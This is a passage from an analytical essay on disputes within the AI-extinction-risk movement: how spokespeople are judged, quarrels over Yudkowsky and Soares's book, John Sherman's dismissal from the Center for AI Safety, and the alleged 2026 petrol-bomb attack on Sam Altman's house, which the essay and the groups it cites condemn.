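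Others replied that judging people's reliability was unavoidable. One said that people have to decide whom to listen to because there is more important knowledge than anyone can study in a lifetime. Another imagined having ten hours to form a view on the dangers of nanotechnology, with no training in chemistry or engineering, and said it might be sensible to spend most of that time finding out what various people believed and how much weight to give them. But this person largely agreed with the objection when it came to specialists, and thought it would be a bad sign if they spent more than a fifth as much space on one another's reliability as on the arguments. A third said that since many people defer to Yudkowsky's forecasts, it was a service to examine how his earlier ones had turned out.

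Yudkowsky discussed the general problem in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He argued that once you know exactly why an expert believes something and can check the reasons, you learn little more from the expert's standing. He accepted that people can rarely check everything, so authority still carries some weight.

Claims about AI risk are especially hard to check. When readers of the 2023 podcast discussion asked for a rigorous written version of the argument, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a paper he had written with two colleagues. One reader found it clear and concise, but complained that it never explained how an AI would get into weapons factories, which the reader considered the most critical step. Someone replied that nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent opponent will do. That may well be correct, but it gives ordinary readers nothing to check,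 so they can fairly ask what the experts think.

A degree is still a crude way to judge this, because it shows only that a person once completed a course. The listener needs to know how well the person predicts, and a record of past forecasts is better evidence of that. The most eminent experts also disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, but LeCun, unlike the other two, remains sceptical of the risk. A listener who goes by credentials will learn that some leading scientists take extinction seriously, so the idea isn't confined to cranks, but this comes nowhere near supporting Yudkowsky's estimate of 99%.

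A speaker without credentials can also cite people who have them. Yudkowsky, for example, could begin an interview by naming the Nobel laureates who share his concern. So asking spokespeople to cite experts is easier to defend than asking them to be experts. Experiments could measure how much audiences respond to a speaker's credentials, but the forum debaters didn't cite any.

### Salamon on "PR" and reputation

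Anna Salamon, who helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, wrote an essay in 2021 that objectors could use against much of this advice. In *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not*, she distinguishes two ways of caring what others think. People who protect their reputation, or honour, have fixed standards and want others to know that they keep to them. Her example is the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. People who manage PR have no such standards and try to guess which words or actions might upset someone, especially the media, so that they can avoid them.

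Salamon expects the first habit to be basically fine and the second to do harm. Someone who is guessing at other people's reactions can always imagine another person who might be offended, so the fear keeps growing, and she thinks it tends to stop people from communicating anything. She also notices that people think they need a consultant to advise them on PR but can know for themselves what honour requires. In a later forum comment, she said she wanted to belong to a movement where people "hold their heads up, say what they think is true" and don't worry about PR as such.

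Complaints about the hat and the goggles are mostly about PR in her sense, because they start from what some viewer might think. But her essay also partly supports the critics. A movement could require its speakers to prepare for every interview, or to refuse to debate anyone who won't give a name. Those are fixed standards, and critics who ask for them are asking the movement to protect its reputation. *Please be serious* makes both kinds of request, and its request to choose opponents more carefully is the better one.

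A later reviewer of Salamon's essay accepted that there are two different procedures, one with a natural limit and one without, but doubted that "honour" and "PR" were the right names for them. The reviewer would also have presented the claim that PR leads to jumping at shadows as something for people to consider about themselves. Another reader thought that worrying about PR is sometimes a necessary evil, since a candidate for office has more to lose than a small organisation. Salamon's example of duelling also blurs the distinction between honour and PR. She says that a gentleman of 1800 was defending his adherence to society's unwritten standards, but society has unwritten standards about dress as well, so a speaker who puts on a tie out of respect for the occasion may be acting honourably in her sense.

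### Alexander's respectability cascades

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay "Respectability Cascades" offers a reason to want disreputable speakers. As he restated the idea in *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars* (2021), many people may hold a view that respectable people can't express. At first only very unrespectable people will say it, because they don't mind being outcasts. Everyone attacks them, but they are "still basically standing" afterwards, which encourages slightly more respectable people to speak. Those people encourage others with a little more to lose, until anyone can express the view without much stigma. This resembles Granovetter's thresholds, except that Alexander predicts who will go first.

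On Alexander's account, a man with no degree and an odd hat is the right person to start the process. Harsh criticism needn't stop it, since seeing him withstand criticism encourages others. But if his allies persuaded him to withdraw, or an employer dismissed him, people watching would learn that those who speak out get pushed out. Alexander's idea is therefore a stronger objection to severe policing than to rude comments.

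He has also described the reverse process, in *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, where a harmless word, image or habit can become disreputable because respectable people stop using it. Suppose 100 people say in public that AI could kill everyone, and ten of them are cranks. A stranger who hears one of them has a 10% chance of hearing a crank. If 80 of the respectable speakers go quiet, the chance rises to 50%, and the stranger has good reason to be more suspicious, although the claim is as true as before. The remaining respectable speakers then have more reason to go quiet too.

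Alexander despises people who start such cascades and pities those who join early out of fear. He usually gives in himself when a cascade is about 70% complete, as a compromise between principle and self-preservation, but he says some things are worth never giving up.

History only partly fits the idea of a respectability cascade. Alexander uses gay rights as an example, but the Mattachine Society, one of the first gay activist groups in the United States, began its work nearly 20 years before the Stonewall protests of 1969. Such groups made a point of being respectable, and the historian George Chauncey told TIME that the young protesters relied on their earlier work, even when they didn't know it. Eminent people were also early to fear AI. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually, half a century before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

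The theory also gives some support to people who want conventional speakers. A cascade succeeds only when respectable people join it, and they may take a long time. *respectability cascade*, an entry in a wiki about Alexander's blog, quotes his guess at how the conformity of the 1950s broke down: new ideas passed from "a few mad geniuses" to artists, academics, journalists and then the general population, and reached the government last. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait for that, and will want people who can talk to legislators now.

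By 2026, saying that AI could kill everyone no longer required a speaker with nothing to lose. If Alexander is right, the movement still needs someone who doesn't mind ridicule to make Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that superintelligence almost certainly will kill everyone.

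## The objection that public quarrels help opponents

Yudkowsky and Soares made that stronger claim in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Some of their allies praised it, and others published criticisms. The lukewarm reception dismayed Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates!*, and Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US. They said the movement had become a circular firing squad, a group whose members attack one another.

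### The complaint about LessWrong

In Doom Debates' *Are We A Circular Firing Squad?* (2025), Shapira and Elmore spent nearly an hour going through reviews of the book. Some came from newspapers outside the movement, but others came from people who share many of its fears, such as William MacAskill. Shapira was most upset with LessWrong. He wrote that Yudkowsky could get onto the bestseller list but not to the top of the website he had founded. According to Shapira, the site's leaders regard rallying support for an important claim as "political fighting" and expect some other community to do it, though he says no such community exists. He says this is why people from LessWrong who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more work for AI companies instead of campaigning for a pause.

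About nine months later, Elmore returned to the subject in an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said people on LessWrong had been more excited about critiques of the book than about the book. If she pressed them, they would admit it was good that Yudkowsky was getting the word out, but they didn't seem to care much. She called this a "missing mood" and said it was the betrayal that finally made her leave effective altruism and the LessWrong community.

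Public quarrels could help the movement's opponents by giving them things to quote. They could also keep outsiders from noticing how much members agree on, or use up members' time and goodwill. The evidence for these three effects differs considerably.

### Quoting allies against one another

A lobbyist who wanted to discredit Yudkowsky could quickly find someone in the movement who thinks his podcasts did much more harm than good. But most of the incidents that people in the movement describe are about something else.

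Leahy and Gabe complained in 2023 that Dario Amodei had used responsible scaling policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They added that "all AGI Racers use this against us", meaning everyone competing to build AGI, but didn't quote any of them. They may be right about what people tell them in private meetings, which leave no public record. But Amodei was using a policy proposal, not an ally's complaint about a spokesperson, and he could have done so even if nobody in the movement had ever criticised anyone. Moderates would have to stop recommending moderate policies to deny him that argument.

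Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize attacked Yudkowsky and Soares at length in November 2025 without quoting any ally's criticism of them. They could easily have quoted Clara Collier, whose review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, had made some of the same points two months earlier. Collier thought the book's thesis was "selectively permeable to evidence", and the Mechanize founders called it unfalsifiable. Both also argued that real chatbots have misbehaved in recognisably human ways, which doesn't suggest that they have alien motives. Opponents can evidently think of these objections without the movement's help. The founders also complained that the movement has no single text to answer, which suggests that its disagreements were a nuisance to them.

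In the 2026 debate, the anonymous "AI lab director" jibed that Yudkowsky shouldn't have come. *Please be serious*, a paper from Yudkowsky's own side, then endorsed the jibe and brought it to a second audience, which probably helped the director slightly.

One of Mechanize's founders did use the movement's harsh language against it. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting an AI company. He offered this as a little evidence that many effective altruists now treat slowing AI down as part of their identity. A commenter attributed the insult to Elmore, called it pretty unreasonable, and said she didn't speak for the movement. So Elmore, who complains about the firing squad, seems to have supplied the insult he used, and an ally criticised her in public to try to limit the damage.

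Lobbyists have probably quoted Yudkowsky's allies to legislators at some point, but these incidents don't show that this is a regular drawback of criticising spokespeople, which is what the objectors claim.

### Agreement that outsiders can't see

On 23 September 2025, Shapira posted *Statement of Support for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* on LessWrong. He wanted readers and outsiders to know how many people on the site agreed with the book, and he called this mutual knowledge. He modelled the post on the 2023 extinction statement, which he still cites whenever someone online claims that nobody serious worries about extinction.

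Shapira had a good explanation for why LessWrong might look more divided than it is. Readers vote for posts when they want to see more like them, and they tend to want new arguments. Suppose 90 of 100 readers agree with the book and ten don't. The 90 have little to add, so only one in 30 writes a post, while half of the ten write one. A visitor will find three supportive posts and five critical ones, and may conclude that most of the community rejects a book that nine-tenths of it accepts. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2009, that people like him announce their disagreements but keep quiet when they agree.

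But Shapira had trouble stating what everyone was supposed to agree on. His first version, preserved in a copy called *We Support "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, said that superintelligence built in the next decade or two would have a "terrifyingly high (15%+)" chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. A commenter replied that this was an absurd summary of a book that claims something much stronger. The commenter, who was undecided about signing, estimated a 45% chance of an AI takeover and a 30% chance that a takeover would lead to human extinction, or about 13.5% for both.

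Shapira changed the statement to use the book's claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, and asked people to agree that this was "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right". Another reader said they didn't know what "all-too-plausibly" meant. Shapira answered that anyone unsure could flip a coin or not take part, since he was trying to count people who had a clear answer.

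The vague wording makes more people willing to sign, but outsiders learn less from it. One commenter put the chance of doom at about 60% and endorsed the title but not the book. Another had preordered the book and bought two more copies as gifts, one for a mathematics professor. This commenter wanted the professor to judge the arguments for himself, and said that what mattered was the issue, "not supporting MIRI or any particular book". A count of supporters would not show some of the differences between these people.

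People who disagree about the size of the risk might still agree about what to do. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, defended the book's title in a post called *The title is reasonable* and shared a tweet by Soares in the comments. Soares found it weird that someone could say "this tech I'm making has a 25% chance of killing everyone" without adding that the world would be better off if everyone, including the speaker, was stopped. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% can't honestly agree that everyone will die, but could agree with Soares that nobody should build the technology. A statement about policy would probably have revealed more agreement than one about the book.

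A comment on another LessWrong post, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, describes a better way to write such a statement. The organiser should first ask the main researchers what they would sign, then expect to revise the text several times. Shapira published his text first and revised it after people objected.

### LessWrong's reasons for not rallying

The longest reply to Shapira's statement came from a commenter who wanted LessWrong to remain a place where people can go "to think, not fight". The commenter said that when a discussion becomes political, people start treating arguments as soldiers and surveys as statements of support. They later said they didn't object to mutual knowledge, coordination or politics elsewhere, and thought a statement of support might be a sensible political move. They believed the moderators also didn't want such moves on LessWrong.

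The commenter also worried about groupthink. The 2023 statement worked because the public listens to eminent scientists, but according to the commenter, only LessWrong members care what LessWrong members think. If the new statement persuaded anyone, it would be members who signed because other members had. Their signatures would make it look more convincing and attract more signatures, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. Shapira didn't accept that outsiders ignore LessWrong, but said that if they did, his case would still be about half as strong, because members would benefit from knowing what the others believed.

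By the end they had nearly agreed on an alternative. The commenter would have been happy to have readers vote on a list of claims quoted from the book, or give probabilities for them, and Shapira thought the results would be an even stronger signal of what the community believed. Hiding the totals until the vote closed would be better still, so that nobody could copy the majority.

The people who run LessWrong had already discussed a related question before the book came out, when they redesigned the site's front page around the book. Eric Neyman, a LessWrong user, was glad for people to order the book, but he valued LessWrong as a neutral place to discuss ideas and thought the redesign made the site seem to be endorsing the book's message.

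Oliver Habryka, who leads the team, replied that LessWrong often promotes opinionated writing, including posts he disagrees with. He had read an advance copy of the book and said he would have featured it "independently of its object-level conclusions" if it had been a post. He said he would gladly do something similar for a well-written book on the subject by an author he disagreed with. He was less comfortable promoting a commercial product, especially one that readers couldn't yet read for themselves.

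Habryka's colleagues described their motives somewhat differently. One compared the promotion to an upvote, which marks something as worth reading rather than signalling agreement. This person guessed there was an 80% to 95% chance that it was the team's normal promotion of good writing, and a 5% to 20% chance that the book got extra effort because they agreed with it. Someone else who had worked on the banner thought advertising used up some of the site's credibility, but that the subject was important enough to be "worth spending down some points on".

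LessWrong did more for the book than Shapira's complaint suggests. The team gave it a dark, space-themed front page that Habryka called "a bunch more intense" than anything they had done before. Shapira knew about the banner, but wanted the posts below it to look supportive too. That would have required readers to vote for posts because of the side they took. One reader agreed with his statement but refused to upvote it on that basis, saying that such voting is a standard way for discussion sites to fail.

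LessWrong's policy is reasonable for a discussion site. A reader who knows that members vote for good arguments can learn something from what reaches the top, but would learn much less if members voted to help a cause. Shapira more or less accepted this by 2026, when he said that the site belonged to the team and he was mainly sad nobody else had taken on the job.

### What the lack of support cost

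The book seems to have done well without LessWrong's help. Shapira admitted that he was surprised by its success outside the community, and pointed to members of Congress who had taken up the issue, especially Bernie Sanders. Elmore thought the book had clearly affected Sanders, and said she still heard every day about people who had joined PauseAI because they read it. We can't know whether more praise from LessWrong would have sold more copies or persuaded more senators. But if visible division had been very damaging, the book should have done worse.

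People who agreed with the book could also show it in other ways. A month after publication, the Future of Life Institute released a statement against building superintelligence for now. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz said he had signed it and cited the book's title to explain the danger.

Shapira's claim about careers is harder to believe. Many people who join AI companies despite fearing AI think that a careful company is better than a careless one, or that safety research has to happen where the models are. They would have known that some people on LessWrong wanted a pause. A list of signatures might have changed a few minds, but Shapira gives no evidence that people took these jobs because there wasn't one.

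### Time and goodwill

Elmore is the best example of someone whose relationships have suffered. Leading protests against AI companies strained some of her closest relationships in AI safety, according to *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (Shapira, 2025). Elmore says insiders care more about their reputation in the technology industry than about reducing the risk. When she asked early on why they didn't talk to the public, they told her the ideas were so weird that doing so would make the community look bad.

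By her second long conversation with Shapira, she had moved from San Francisco to Washington to work with elected officials and was publicly criticising many former or current allies. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic and described Mowshowitz's work as "the definition of regulatory capture". She also criticised Yudkowsky and Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US. In his introduction, Shapira asked whether she risked alienating allies for little benefit.

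Elmore could answer that people at Anthropic aren't her allies, so criticising them isn't infighting. She wants elected governments to stop AI development until it is safe, and doesn't trust anyone who is reluctant to stop "the speeding train with no brakes". If she is right that the disagreement is this deep, politeness wouldn't have saved the friendships, and each side may do better work without the other. That answer doesn't apply to her attacks on Yudkowsky, though, since she says PauseAI and MIRI have the same main goal.

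The quarrel between Shapira and LessWrong did less damage. He tweeted that the site "crab-buckets" anyone who tries to turn a majority belief into mutual knowledge, comparing its members to crabs that pull back any crab trying to climb out. The commenter who feared groupthink took this personally and called his conduct disingenuous, and several replies then disputed who had been arguing fairly. But the following May, Shapira announced in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* that *Doom Debates!* was sponsoring LessOnline, LessWrong's annual conference. He also recorded *Will AI actually destroy humanity?* there on 6 June, debating attendees one at a time. People who enjoy arguing may recover from a public argument more easily than Shapira feared.

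Potential allies might be less forgiving. That same September, LessWrong users argued about Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had spoken against AI at NatCon, a conference for national conservatives. The argument was mostly about his behavior on Twitter. Habryka appreciated some of Miller's work but objected to what he described as hundreds of insulting and aggressive tweets. Another user replied that Habryka had himself broken ordinary rules of polite discussion, and warned that American conservatives might be reading the thread to decide whether they wanted such people as allies. Someone else doubted that this group of conservatives had enough influence over Republican policy to justify so much concern.

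The warning could have supported either side. Conservatives who liked Miller might resent Habryka for criticising him, but those embarrassed by the tweets might be relieved that somebody had. Habryka's critic was guessing how conservatives would react, just as critics of Yudkowsky's clothes guess how the general public will react.

### What allies learn from criticism

The dispute over Shapira's statement also shows why a movement needs public criticism. He had said publicly that the book claimed a risk of at least 15%, when its title says that everyone dies. If the first commenter had kept quiet for the sake of unity, LessWrong members might have signed a misleading summary of a book they were trying to help.

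In her review, Collier says she worries about superintelligence herself but thinks the book argues for its conclusion badly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real chance to make a superintelligence safe, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Collier thinks this depends on AI going from weak to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. If the change is gradual, she argues, people can study systems that are dangerous but still controllable and use what they learn on the next ones. She says the book gives the idea of a sudden change only two sentences, in its introduction, and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a sudden change.

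This disagreement affects what governments should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thinks this proposal follows from their particular beliefs about how superintelligence will arrive, so she doesn't accept that any book is welcome as long as it draws attention to the danger. A legislator considering the proposal should want to hear her objection, and the movement should want to find out whether it is correct.

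Collier criticizes the book without policing its authors. She makes a few remarks about style, such as calling the book slightly less condescending than their earlier work, but she doesn't ask them to stop talking or to send someone more respectable. She refers new readers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts, where she thinks he makes the argument properly. Shapira and Elmore discussed her review as part of the "firing squad", but the phrase is misleading if it covers both an argument about how quickly AI will improve and a demand that Yudkowsky stop speaking in public.

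Criticism also makes praise more credible. Suppose a senator thinks the book is as likely to be right as wrong. Praise from a reviewer who would praise anything by Yudkowsky should leave her at 50%. Another reviewer might praise the book 80% of the time if it were right and 20% if it were wrong, and their praise should raise her confidence to 80%. Collier notes that Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers while admitting that they were less certain than its authors. The senator has more reason to listen to them than to a community that always praises its founder.

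### Whether asking critics to be quiet is message discipline

Telling allies to stop criticising Yudkowsky in public imposes message discipline on critics instead of spokespeople. It asks them to consider how their words will sound to outsiders and to withhold some criticism for the good of the movement. Like policing spokespeople, this can discourage people from speaking openly, especially if they think the book's main argument is wrong and have seen people accuse reviewers of helping the enemy.

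Alexander writes in his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that neither MIRI nor its more moderate allies want to change their message for the sake of public relations, but that each side happens to think its own message is better public relations. Each can therefore sincerely see the other as the one doing damage. Shapira and Elmore also made their complaint on a public podcast, when they could have written to LessWrong's team privately. If public quarrels between allies help opponents, the objection applies to their complaint too.

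Objectors can avoid most of this difficulty by distinguishing between a spokesperson's manner and their arguments. Advice about Yudkowsky's hat can stay private, but if he makes a bad argument to the public, they need to hear what is wrong with it.

Shapira wanted people who agreed with the book to say so, and they could have done that and still published their criticisms. Elmore asks for more when she complains about the missing mood, because she objects to her allies' tone. Someone who thinks the book is important but badly argued can recommend it with reservations, but would have to fake the enthusiasm she wants.

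## Violent language and the limits of the objections

Talk of burning down AI laboratories might put people in physical danger, unlike hats and gloomy forecasts. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. People who defend Yudkowsky's right to dress as he likes have to decide whether their objections to policing spokespeople also protect violent language, and whether it matters if the speaker is employed by an organisation.

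### John Sherman's two weeks at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman around the middle of 2025. He had won a Peabody Award as a journalist and had started a podcast on extinction risk about 18 months earlier. The center's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, described him as its "national spokesperson", available to television, radio, podcasts and print. In it, Sherman described in graphic terms how AI would kill everyone his listeners loved, and said it was "time to get loud".

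The centre parted with him a little over two weeks later, after the clips about burning down laboratories had surfaced. It had put his graphic description of extinction in its own press release, so it evidently didn't mind alarming language in itself. But it objected to the "connotation" of his remarks, which left onlookers to guess what he had done wrong.

Shapira publicised the dismissal on Twitter. The dismissal dismayed an Effective Altruism Forum user called dirk, who understood Sherman to have said that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they knew how great the risk was. dirk thought the centre had given in to a pressure campaign and put social status above truth. dirk also thought the centre had failed to protect its image, because firing Sherman implied that the campaigners had a point.

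Other forum users were less sure. One said the podcast hadn't made them any more violent and that the centre could simply not have hired Sherman, though they understood why an organisation would want to be firm about non-violence. Another guessed that the centre was protecting the respectable image that let it raise money from big donors and push for legislation. They thought the dismissal was probably a mistake, and after rereading the statement still couldn't tell whether the centre had given in to pressure or been surprised by what Sherman said. A third thought people needed to say the sort of thing Sherman had said, but perhaps at an organisation that didn't have to build alliances.

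### Incitement and responsibility

Sherman's harshest critic in that discussion thought his remarks came "perilously close" to inciting violence. The critic argued that a public speaker is talking to everyone who listens, including people who are unwell or already drawn to violence. The critic said that up to six people might already have died partly because of ideas from the community around LessWrong, though the killers almost certainly had other problems too.

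A defender of Sherman replied that incitement has a legal meaning. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Sherman had not called for any action. The critic answered that a person can speak irresponsibly without breaking the law, and that the question was whether Sherman had. The defender was right about the law, but it didn't settle the matter, because a non-profit can still decide that it wants a different spokesperson even if the Constitution protects Sherman from prosecution.

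They also disagreed about what Sherman had meant. dirk heard a prediction about the public, while the critic heard a recommendation. Sherman later said he had meant only that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down, which supports dirk's interpretation. But someone who saw the clip without that explanation might well have heard a recommendation.

On 22 November 2025, the critic added a note saying the warning had proved more prescient than they could have realised. The day before, members of the activist group Stop AI had found the home of one of their activists unlocked and empty. They publicly warned that he might be a danger to himself or others and alerted security staff at the big AI companies, although they knew of no specific threat. Techdirt cites an early December report that police were still looking for him over death threats that had shut an OpenAI office.

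PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's group, said that it had nothing to do with Stop AI and that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain non-violent and obey the law. Elmore evidently accepts this strict message discipline, though she complains bitterly about allies criticising Yudkowsky.

### Speaking in an employer's name

Listeners to Sherman's own podcast, the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, could take his remarks as his opinion, but as the centre's national spokesperson he would have been speaking for colleagues who had to meet legislators the next day. An organisation has to be able to choose who speaks for it, and Sherman remained free to say what he believed elsewhere. The podcast still lists him as its host.

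The chilling effect is still a serious objection to dismissals like Sherman's, because others who need a salary will notice them. Sherman had been publishing his show for a year and a half before the centre hired him. If the centre had listened to more episodes first, it could have quietly turned him down or agreed with him on what he would say in future. By dismissing him over a compilation of clips, it gave everyone else with a long public record a reason to worry about that record.

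The objection that nobody takes the speaker's place is weaker here, because an employer can advertise the job. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, as Head of Public Engagement, to turn safety research into stories for a wider audience. Someone worried about respectability politics will notice that a corporate communications strategist replaced a podcaster who wanted to get loud. But she may be just as frank about extinction, in which case the centre's message will not have softened.

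It's much harder to separate Yudkowsky from his employer. He wrote in TIME under his own name, but he founded MIRI, which has a draft treaty on the same subject. No statement from its press office would persuade the public that he speaks only for himself.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened the people inside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. Federal authorities called the attack domestic terrorism (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*). The man was allegedly carrying a document that called for crimes against AI executives and investors and had a section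 on humanity's "impending extinction" (Henrys, *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*).

There was also gunfire at the house within three days, but the authorities attributed only the petrol bomb to hatred of AI, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The man faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At the latest reported hearing, on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide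 whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

The man had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. None of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. They banned him after the attack. One moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

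### Whether warnings cause attacks

Some people in the technology industry blamed the movement. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" and described the suspect as a PauseAI member, a claim the group disputes. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026). Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

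That request is awkward coming from Altman. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that he and other AI chief executives have talked about AI in existential terms for a decade. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) opens its argument with a documentary trailer in which technology industry figures themselves predict disaster. If merely claiming that AI could kill everyone is too dangerous, Altman shouldn't have signed the 2023 extinction statement either.

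The belief that superintelligence will kill everyone could plausibly contribute to an attack. As Transformer explains, a radicalised young man who is sure of it might think that violence against one executive is the lesser evil. John Alioto, an AI engineer who thinks the movement uses violent rhetoric, debated Shapira a few days after the attack. He said that people like Shapira can trace every step from today's AI to the end of the world, but struggle to see how violent rhetoric might affect anyone.

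Tan is also right that an attack was predictable, in a weak sense. Suppose a warning reaches ten million people, and each has a one in ten million chance of responding with violence. The chance that at least one does is about 63%, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. That figure would rise to 86% if careless wording doubled each person's chance, and fall to 39% if speakers halved each person's chance by condemning violence clearly and often.

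Nobody knows the real rates, but the example shows that an attack can be likely even when the warning is true and almost everyone who hears it behaves well. The speaker therefore isn't necessarily at fault just because someone could have predicted an attack. Critics have a better case when they can point to wording that made an attack more likely and that the speaker could have changed without hiding a belief. Sherman's talk of burning laboratories is wording of that kind, unlike a plain statement that AI may cause human extinction.

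In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replies to the accusations. He ridicules the idea that a claim about AI must be false because someone might use it to justify violence. He accepts that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, and says that they do. But he doesn't think a society should stop discussing an important danger because a disturbed person might react badly.

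Yudkowsky also argues that private violence couldn't prevent extinction. Companies would replace any executive they lost, and researchers at a ruined company would go to its rivals. If 5% of AI research stopped, he says, superintelligence would still kill everyone slightly later. He therefore compares someone who attacks an AI executive to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. One commenter thought the people who most need to hear this comparison would miss its point, because an attacker sees the executive as part of the cause of the danger and hopes to gain time. Yudkowsky's point about replacements answers such a person better than the comparison does.

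PauseAI calls violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for", a position that doesn't rely on a calculation. That is safer to tell a large audience, since someone suffering from psychosis, as the defence says this man was, may get the calculation wrong.

The group also argues that organised protest makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something to do. PauseAI offers them petitions, marches and meetings with legislators. It says the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, but the attack is poor evidence either way. The suspect's contact with PauseAI didn't prevent the attack he is accused of, but he took no part in its campaigns, so his case can't show whether taking part makes violence less likely.

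Toning down warnings about extinction might not calm people much. In Qureshi's account of a June 2026 interview, the journalist Jasmine Sun attributes the backlash against AI, including its violent fringe, more to distrust of corporate power than to technical fears.

The four objections do very little to defend a speaker who seems to approve of private attacks. The movement is better off if such a speaker withdraws, even if nobody else takes the interview. Asking people not to encourage arson isn't respectability politics, because the request protects potential victims. The concern about public quarrels is, in this case, a reason to criticize the remark publicly. Opponents will quote it whatever happens, and if allies complain only in private, the public may assume that they agree with it. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI both openly condemned the April attack, and it would have looked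 very odd if they hadn't.

The remaining objection is the chilling effect. The movement loses nothing if people stop talking about burning down buildings, but disowning a speaker for such talk may also deter others from talking about extinction, which would be a serious loss. Anyone who disowns a speaker for violent language can reduce that danger by saying exactly which remark was unacceptable and which of the speaker's claims they still agree with.

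### Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence

In the 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The investor Marc Andreessen and others called this a call for violence at the time, and did so again after the attack on Altman's house. Alioto took the same view in his debate with Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*

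Shapira agreed that an airstrike is violent. But he said Yudkowsky had proposed a treaty, which would involve force only if someone broke it and diplomacy failed. Any law with a penalty could lead to force in the same way, and Shapira thought it was misleading to describe such a policy as a call for violence.

Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful from unlawful force. Lawful force, when it works as it should, is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", because people know the rules and can stay safe by following them. They can't protect themselves this way from a stranger who has decided to start fires. One commenter accepted this but objected that governments can also use force capriciously and against their own rules.

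Alioto had a stronger objection. The sentence before the one about the airstrike concerns a country "outside the agreement", which, as Alioto pointed out, would never have accepted the treaty. He also noted that Yudkowsky made no exception for allies and that people work in data centres. When Shapira described the target as a violator of the treaty, Alioto correctly told him that he was misstating Yudkowsky's position. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, and the United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Yudkowsky could argue that stopping superintelligence is self-defence, but other governments might not accept that, and the strike could start a war.

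The article proposes that states use violence in some circumstances, possibly against countries that never agreed to the rules, but it doesn't call for private citizens to use any. A truck bomb at one data centre would not help bring about the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky wanted, and he says he thought the wording made clear that he meant state action. Opponents have since attributed to him phrases about bombing and nuking data centres that he says he never used.

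Shapira and Alioto also discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of mentioning airstrikes. The softer phrase would have left readers unsure what he wanted governments to do. Yudkowsky says vague threats are dangerous, and he cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite wording of Britain's warnings for weakness.

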